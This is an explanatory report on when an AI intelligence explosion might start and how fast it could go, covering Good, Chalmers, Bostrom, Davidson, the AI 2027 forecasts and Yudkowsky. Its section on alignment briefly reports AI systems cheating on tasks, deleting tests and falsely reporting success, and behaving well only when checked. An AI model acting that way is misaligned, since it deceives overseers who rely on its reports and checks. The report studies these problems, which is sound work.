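# When an intelligence explosion would start, how fast it would go, and whether aligned first systems would make it safe

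## What an intelligence explosion is, and what counts as human-level AI

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, when no machine could do research. By 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies openly aimed to automate the rest of the work.

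How much AI progress must speed up to count as an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of choice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it an explosion when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. This report uses their definition unless it says otherwise, though they admit that nobody has yet made it precise enough to measure.

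### Good's argument

The general thought is older than the phrase. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. Good supplied a mechanism. In an IBM research lecture, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, observed that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote:

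1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers again. The process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

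Step 4 doesn't follow directly from step 3, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher, fills this gap in *The Singularity*, his reconstruction of the argument. People built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can build something more intelligent than anything people can build, including itself. To extend this to later generations, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

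The thesis could fail if gains shrink quickly enough from one generation to the next. Suppose a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then levels off at a little over 20%, and there is no explosion. The thesis could also fail because cleverer systems need not be better designers.

The argument doesn't specify how long each generation of machines takes to produce the next. Every step would still hold if each generation took twenty years. The argument also assumes more than it needs. Good starts from a machine that is better than everyone at everything, but the argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without referring to intelligence. His version requires only that systems with some ability, such as programming, can use it to create systems with more of that ability, and that the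 abilities people care about increase along with it. He notes that the process need not start at the human level, but doubts that less intelligent systems would have the necessary skill.

### One turn of the loop

A modern version of Good's cycle might go like this. A company runs many thousands of copies of its best model. Some copies read the records of past training runs and propose a change, such as a different way of choosing which data the next model is trained on and when. Other copies write the code, train a few small models with the change and a few without it, and compare them. Most proposals fail, but this one cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a tenth. The company trains a successor with this change and dozens like it, checks the result, and replaces the old model with it. The successor then proposes better changes and tests them faster.

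Chan and colleagues divide the mechanism into two parts: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. A model uses very roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Allowing a factor of ten either way, that output is equivalent to the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The figure assumes AI systems that are already as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts only working days, so it greatly overstates the value of the workforce if the AI researchers all have the same ideas.

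The generation time is how long AI systems take to produce an improved successor and get it working on research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks that most models of the process neglect it. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon stop. In that sense, recursive self-improvement had clearly begun by 2026, but this doesn't settle whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

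### Software, chip design and chip production

The cycle above changes only software (algorithms, data and training methods). AI could also improve chips or make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops by what each round of improvement has to wait for.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What each round waits for | Rough delay |
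|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model | About three months, much less for adjustments to an existing model |
| Chip design | Research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Fitting the new technology into factories and producing a stock of chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, with robots | Building new factories | Years |

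Forethought expects automation to arrive in the same order. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies own the records of how their staff do it. Much chip design knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and testing a design requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

A software intelligence explosion is one that the first loop drives alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It could be the most sudden kind, and most of the current debate is about it. If software alone is not enough to cause an explosion, the slower loops could still add to its effect later and produce one that starts gradually.

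### Rival definitions

People who agree about the self-improvement loop can still disagree about what to call an explosion. Muehlhauser (2012), in an exchange with the computer scientist Drew McDermott, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. That definition sets no time limit, so forty years of steady self-improvement would satisfy it, even though that is much slower than compressing years of progress into months.

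*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a broader idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress in general speeds up, including progress in AI. The median respondent gave this argument roughly an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level was 10%, rising to 60% for within thirty years. So the same researchers look evenly split or rather sceptical, depending on which kind of explosion is meant.

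In the strictest sense, which comes from mathematics, capability grows to infinity in a finite time. In Chalmers's theoretical example, every system needs two years, as it experiences them, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many rounds. Physics rules out this end point, as Chalmers says, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity, so refuting the strict version does little to refute the others.

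Self-sustaining acceleration is a more modest notion, in which AI progress speeds up even though human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. Chan and colleagues, who take the term from Cunningham and colleagues' *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), treat it as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. It is not sufficient, because the acceleration could be too slight for most people to notice, as it would be if the time AI takes to double in efficiency shrank by one day a year.

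### Four milestones that "human-level" blurs

The least demanding milestone is an AI that codes as well as the best engineers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls it the Automated Coder and defines it as the full automation of coding.

AI research involves a lot besides writing code. Researchers also have to decide which experiments should get computing power, notice when a promising result is really a bug, and know when to give up on an idea. AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all of this at least as well as human experts. Figures from Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, give some idea of how far off that is. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but in August it was completing just 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

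Human-level AI matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, including teaching, contract law, medical diagnosis, running a shop and AI research. Definitions vary, and Chalmers requires only the level of an average human. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chalmers suggests it would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

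These milestones need not come in this order. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it gives a company a large advantage. But judgement about which research is worth doing might be one of the last things AI learns.

Whether an intelligence explosion begins before, at or after human-level AI depends on the order in which AI masters AI research and other work. Suppose a system becomes able to do all AI research in January 2030 and immediately sets off an explosion. If no AI can competently teach a class or negotiate a contract until a year later, the explosion begins before human-level AI. If AI had already matched people at teaching, law, accounting and nearly everything else in 2027, and lacked only research judgement, the explosion begins three years after human-level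 AI. If one system reaches both milestones at once, the explosion begins at human-level AI, through the same feedback loop as in the other two cases.

Some of the disagreement over timing is therefore about what else AI can do when it takes over AI research. The remaining, more substantial disagreement is about whether partial automation of research could set off an explosion, and whether even full automation would be enough.

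### Crossover and takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a different marker called crossover, the point after which a system's own work, rather than the work of others on it, drives most of its further improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom's illustrative curve passes human level first, then crossover, then the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and ends at strong superintelligence. Under his definition, though, crossover could come before human level, because a system that was very bad at law could still do most of the work of improving itself.

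The summary gives an example of how far a helpful tool can be from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes very slightly sooner. The feedback matters only if the product does a large part of the work of making it.

"Takeoff" is Bostrom's word for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

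- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes, hours or days

On this scale, an explosion that compresses years of progress into a few months would usually count as moderate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the scenario where automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks under "fast" or "moderate".

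Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, so his measure also leaves out part of the explosion if it begins before AI reaches human level. If progress starts accelerating in January 2030, AI reaches human level in January 2031, and superintelligence follows that July, the takeoff lasts six months by his definition, but the acceleration has lasted eighteen.

The word "slow" can also mislead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano popularised the use of "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. A forecast of a "slow takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author gives a start, an end and a number of years.

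### What aligning a system means

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching. A model that tries and fails to fix a faulty program lacks ability, but deleting the test that exposes the fault and then reporting success is an alignment problem. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Developers cannot write aims directly into a system, so they train it on examples and feedback and then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. This is difficult because a system that behaves well only when it expects a check can pass the same checks as an aligned one. Good's 1959 lecture already called for giving machines "the aim of serving human beings", and in 1965 he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell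 people how to keep it under control. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do more and more of the training and checking of their successors.

The first question is whether an intelligence explosion would start while AI research is only partly automated, at human-level AI, long afterwards, or never. The second is how fast it would go, given that ideas may get harder to find and that running experiments, making chips and training models all take time. The third is about the first AI systems to do most of the work of building and aligning the next generation. If they are aligned, will they align their successors too, and would that make the explosion safe?

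## The view that the explosion begins before human-level AI

People who hold this view expect AI to take over most AI research while it is still worse than humans at much other work. They also expect progress to speed up sharply as that happens, perhaps well before AI is doing most of the research. Either expectation could be right without the other.

### Why AI research might go first

Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, partly because that research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. An AI agent can test a new training method without building a robot, recruiting patients or waiting for a school year to end.

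Clear measures also make a skill easier to train. Developers have recently made models better at mathematics and coding by letting them attempt problems and learn from the successful attempts. Much of AI research suits the same method. Feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

Another reason is that automating AI research would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The last is that AI companies already have the best data on how AI researchers work and employ many people who can tell good research from bad. To automate a law firm, they would have to get the records and expertise from somebody else.

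All of this applies better to coding than to research judgement, because tests show whether a program works but no quick test shows whether a piece of research matters to the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, concede that this could be a serious obstacle to training AI to do research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI research needs such a broad set of abilities that AI might take it over only after general labour. In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad, but still expect early automation because the work is cognitive and companies have the incentive and the data to automate it. They add that coding has so far been one of the jobs most open to automation.

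That is good evidence about coding but weaker evidence about judgement. There is a little evidence on judgement too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research on "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

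### Christiano's argument from weaker systems

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that before there is an AI that could transform the economy within a year, there will be one that is merely very useful. Many people want to make money from AI, so he expected them to use the weaker system as soon as it is worth its cost. On this view, by the time AI reaches human level, its predecessors will have been speeding up research and economic growth for some time.

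Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years or so. In a "slow" takeoff, the economy could double between 2030 and 2034 and double again by the end of 2035. In a fast takeoff, growth might look fairly ordinary until shortly before the one-year doubling.

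The comparison between humans and chimpanzees challenges this view. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets, so perhaps one small step will also take AI from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so our ancestors could stay bad at it until very late. He argued that AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they should find intermediate gains that evolution did not select for.

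His argument is about usefulness in general, but AI research could be a special case. If AI becomes excellent at AI research and little else, an explosion could begin inside a few companies while barely affecting world output. The takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's definition, even if research had sped up quite smoothly.

Firms had so far seen little of the broad effect he expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, far below 19% annual growth.

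### Davidson's model of partial automation

In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson quantified the gradual view by estimating how long it would take to go from AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. His takeoff therefore ends at roughly human-level AI, which is the starting point of Bostrom's.

The model depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Its main inputs are the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do everything, and how much less is enough for 20% of tasks. The AI Futures Project describes the loop that connects them:

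1. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research.
2. That share, together with the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the total research effort.
3. Research effort improves software, with diminishing returns.
4. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, and the loop repeats.

Suppose that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and that effective compute would grow tenfold a year without help from AI. Crossing the gap would then take four years. If AI's help instead raises growth to twentyfold in the first year, fiftyfold in the second and a hundredfold a year in the third, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in the first two years. The remaining tenfold growth takes another half a year, so the crossing takes two and a half years.

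Davidson's central estimate was that the real crossing would take about three years. With his preferred settings, the model had AI that can do everything arriving in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The date was only as reliable as Davidson's estimate of how much compute full automation needs, which he derived from comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks trends in AI test results are now better evidence. The duration depends on the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation, which is also largely a matter of judgement. If most of the tasks need about the same level of ability, the transition will be short, but a few much harder tasks at the end could make it very long.

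### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. Its takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

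Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take humans alone with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at each milestone, and simulated the result. A speed-up of 5 means one week with AI's help achieves as much as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Next step, humans alone | Next step, with AI |
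|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The steps in the last column add up to less than the thirteen months between the first and last dates because the distributions are skewed, so their medians don't add. The dates are also very uncertain, with an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

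On these figures, AI research accelerates well before AI can do everything else. With a speed-up of 25, a year of software progress takes two weeks. The rows before the last don't require an AI that can teach a class or run a business, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve along the way. They estimate that moving from AI research to every other cognitive task takes only about half as much improvement as moving from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher, because they guess that much of the skill will transfer.

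The speed-ups are also guesses, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain their reasoning. A superhuman coder might write experiments 100 times faster, but the experiments would still take time to run, and humans would still have to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore consider what faster coding would let a company do. It could switch its chips to the most valuable project without leaving them idle while somebody writes the code. It could also catch bugs before they ruin an experiment and stop failed runs early. They estimate each effect separately, multiply the estimates to get a speed-up of 5.8, and settle on 5.

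The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, based largely on small surveys. In one, eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The middle answer was 6.25 times. Because the method gave an unbelievable 417 for this milestone, it is also weak support for the 5 it gave for the previous one.

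The team assumed the March 2027 date in its forecast, and was less sure of it than the scenario's title suggests. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that most of the team had thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published.

### What the later models changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasts with the AI Futures Model. The model covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then what happens once humans contribute nothing to AI research. In the model, AI reaches the level of top human experts at virtually all cognitive work in the last stage, so the order of events is the same as in *AI 2027*. The developers warn that their translation of research ability into general ability is very rough.

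With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to the end of 2031, about three to five years later than before. Roughly two years of a five-year delay came from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it has fully automated coding. In the old model, if AI doubled research productivity, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. This ignored diminishing returns, since each further improvement tends to take more work. A bug also exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. The correction matters for the view that the explosion starts early because that view relies on partial automation having large effects.

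The steps after that also became slower. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last if only better research taste drives the speed-up. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations. Lifland's overall estimate was a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

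The dates were sensitive to assumptions about the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one assumption about how the horizon grows could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Its alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and still predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

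The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything also moved about a year and a half earlier.

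By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two ways of estimating the date that don't use time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that AI would have fully automated coding when the speed-up reached 20 times. He expected the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

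All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The update also made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now allows for the training that new software needs before it improves anything. The forecasters judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

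### If research skill runs ahead of everything else

The main objection to this view is that AI might become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Progress would then accelerate on the measures AI companies use, but systems that can run a business or treat patients would arrive no sooner. The explosion would have begun before human-level AI but might not lead to it.

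Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen by separating two kinds of ability. Narrow capabilities are those that help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities are those that matter to the rest of the economy. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of given ability takes half as much computing power. With human labour and chips held constant, growth in A speeds up if

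a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes:

- a is the direct effect of A on the rate at which researchers add to it, since past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder
- b is the effect of narrow capabilities on that rate
- c is the effect of A on narrow capabilities

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to A's current level. If A and the monthly additions to it both rise by 1%, the percentage growth rate stays the same.

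This condition does not include broad capabilities. For them to accelerate as well, the sum plus a further term, d, must also be above 1. The term d is the percentage change in how strongly better algorithms improve broad capabilities for each 1% rise in A. If better algorithms help less and less with broad tasks, d is negative.

With invented values of 0.3 for a, 1 for b × c and −0.5 for d, the first sum is 1.3, so algorithmic progress accelerates, and its growth rate rises by about 23% each time A doubles. The second sum is 0.8, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 13% with each doubling of A, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

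The real value of d is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues think it could be negative if broad abilities depend on scarce data, and they note that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But scores on an index of AI benchmarks have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over a very wide range, which suggests a value near zero for that index. This is only modestly reassuring, because benchmarks are most likely to miss abilities that are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although by their rough calculation even the narrow loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

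A narrow acceleration could also end early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. AI agents cut the first process's use by a factor of 100 but cannot improve the second. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the first process cannot bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

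They also give the best reply to the objection, arguing that narrow systems might discover methods that make their successors broad. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. He thinks these are the two abilities that current systems most plausibly lack, but he isn't sure that AI research needs either. He expects breakthroughs of this kind soon after research accelerates.

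The reply is convincing where researchers can measure what AI systems lack. For example, they can count how many examples a model needs to master an unfamiliar game, so even a narrow system can search for ways to reduce that number. The reply is less convincing where progress depends on slow feedback from the world. A medical AI that needs data from only ten patients instead of ten thousand still has to wait to see whether they recover.

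## The view that it begins at human level and runs fast

Some writers expect AI to contribute little to its own progress until it is about as capable as the people who build it, and then to far surpass them within months, weeks or even days. They reason that human researchers can build AI, so an AI that matches them at everything can build it too. Such an AI can also run as thousands of copies and rewrite its own design, which researchers can't do with their own brains.

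Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the possibility that an AI below that level would be little help in improving AI, just as mice would do little better than chance at redesigning mice. People would then have to do nearly all the work until AI could do real computer science, at which point the feedback would begin quite suddenly.

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the starting point could be lower. His median guess was well below an AI with the talents of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel. He argued that if even that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. So he treats human-level skill at AI research as roughly the latest point at which an explosion could start, and he agrees with the view in this section more on speed than on timing.

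### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom expresses the case for speed in a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how these two quantities change.

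Suppose a human-level system scores 100 on some scale, each extra point takes ten researcher-years, and 100 people are working on it. They add ten points a year and reach 200 after ten years. If copies of the system also do the work of another 1,000 researchers, and their output rises in step with the score, reaching 200 takes about eight months, and so does each later doubling. But if each point also gets harder to gain in proportion to the score, the system gains a little over 100 points a year and never speeds up, so the first doubling takes 11 months and the second takes 23.

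Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, to jump because a human-level system will attract interest and investment, and because after crossover most of the effort will come from the system itself. He expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to stay low or fall, though he finds it hard to judge for algorithms. Progress might be waiting on a single insight that arrives when everything else is ready. A human-level AI could also read the whole internet quickly, and its owners could buy far more hardware. By contrast, he thinks better diet and public health give steeply diminishing returns as ways to raise human intelligence. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but doesn't exclude a slow one.

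The host of the reading group found this unconvincing. An AI that can read very fast will probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and its developers will already be using plenty of hardware if hardware helps. The gains from reading and from extra hardware also happen only once. On investment, the host looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 but measures of technical progress hardly responded, and some followed nearly straight lines.

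The objection about reading has held up well. Language models learned from much of the internet while they were still far below human level, and enormous investment also came before that point. Developers have already used these gains, so they can't arrive suddenly at human level. Bostrom's case now depends on the work that AI systems themselves contribute, and on whether improvements get harder faster than that work grows.

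### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe how this could happen if computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence remain very hard to find. Once somebody found them, people could copy the AI across the available machines, and AIs would quickly outnumber humans.

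Suppose a company has enough computing power to run two copies of a human-level AI, but nobody knows how to write the software. Working that out takes another 15 years, during which the computing power the company can afford doubles every 18 months. Those ten doublings multiply its computing power by about 1,000, so it can run about 2,000 copies on the first day. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an older argument in which cheap hardware comes first and the software follows within about two decades. A twenty-year delay would multiply the number of copies by roughly 10,000.

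AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that the software could instead arrive before the hardware to run it is cheap. The first human-level AI might then need a whole data centre to do one person's work, and the AI workforce could grow only as fast as its owners added chips.

Developers of current models train each generation on about as many chips as they can afford, so they haven't left hardware idle while waiting for a better algorithm. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. This is why Chan and colleagues could estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity would equal at least two million researchers if its models were as good as human experts.

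That is a large overhang, but it has existed for several generations. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of models that do part of a researcher's job. Human-level AI would make those copies much more useful. How sudden the change would be depends on how much the previous generation could already do.

### Copying, speed and shared learning

Besides running in large numbers, digital minds could have other advantages over people with the same abilities. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed several in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, including faster communication, easy copying and the ability to edit their own design.

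Every human researcher has to start from the beginning and needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education. But if one AI learns to find a certain kind of bug, its developers can copy it, and every copy has the skill. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that digital minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. At 1,000 times human speed, a year's thinking would take under nine hours.

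Yudkowsky expects the number of copies to matter least. A hundred people working for one year don't achieve what ten people would in ten years, because some steps have to wait for others. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against "the World", a large group of people who chose their moves together. He argues that speed and larger brains should help more than numbers, and that better-designed minds should help most, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work.

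Current models already have some of these advantages. They write faster than people, and every copy of a model starts with the same skills. They gained these abilities long before reaching human level, which shows that speed and copying aren't enough for an explosion if the model lacks judgement. But a model that acquired an expert's judgement wouldn't need to spend years becoming fast or numerous.

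### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sets out the argument to make clear what an opponent has to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be superintelligence before too long. Each premise is conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems could stop them.

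For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods can't easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. A perfect simulation of an average brain, for example, produces an average mind. But if AI comes from machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. An opponent could reject the premise by claiming that humans are at or near the limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers finds this implausible.

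The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations.

How fast this goes depends on how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about twelve years at three months each, or seven weeks at a day each. Chalmers defends "soon after" on the grounds that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He takes the phrase to mean only "within decades", although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step. His argument therefore supports the claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI, but offers little support for it arriving within days or weeks.

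Experience since 2010 has tended to support the second premise, because developers have extended the same basic methods through many generations of language models. It provides much less evidence about the third. Each generation had more chips, more data and more human researchers behind it, so its gains don't show how much the previous model's intelligence contributed. Critics have concentrated on this weakness. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to defend them successfully.

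### Yudkowsky on reinvestment and human evolution

Yudkowsky thinks the central issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its current ability to improve itself. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

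When Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in 1942, k, the average number of neutrons each neutron led to in the next round, was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to make k 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per round can therefore produce very different speeds, depending on how long the slowest necessary step takes. Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the faster reaction, because it can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

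He considers three possibilities for AI. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more work than the last, self-improvement soon stalls. If returns are only slightly above the break-even point, as they have been for the world economy, growth speeds up gradually. If returns are far above that point and each round of self-improvement is short, there is an intelligence explosion.

His main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed as our ancestors became cleverer. But by his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*.

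Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should then favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

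Natural selection improved brains without using the intelligence it produced, whereas an AI would use its own intelligence to improve itself, so each gain would make it better at achieving the next. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution got steady returns from steady selection pressure, an AI in the same position should improve at an accelerating rate.

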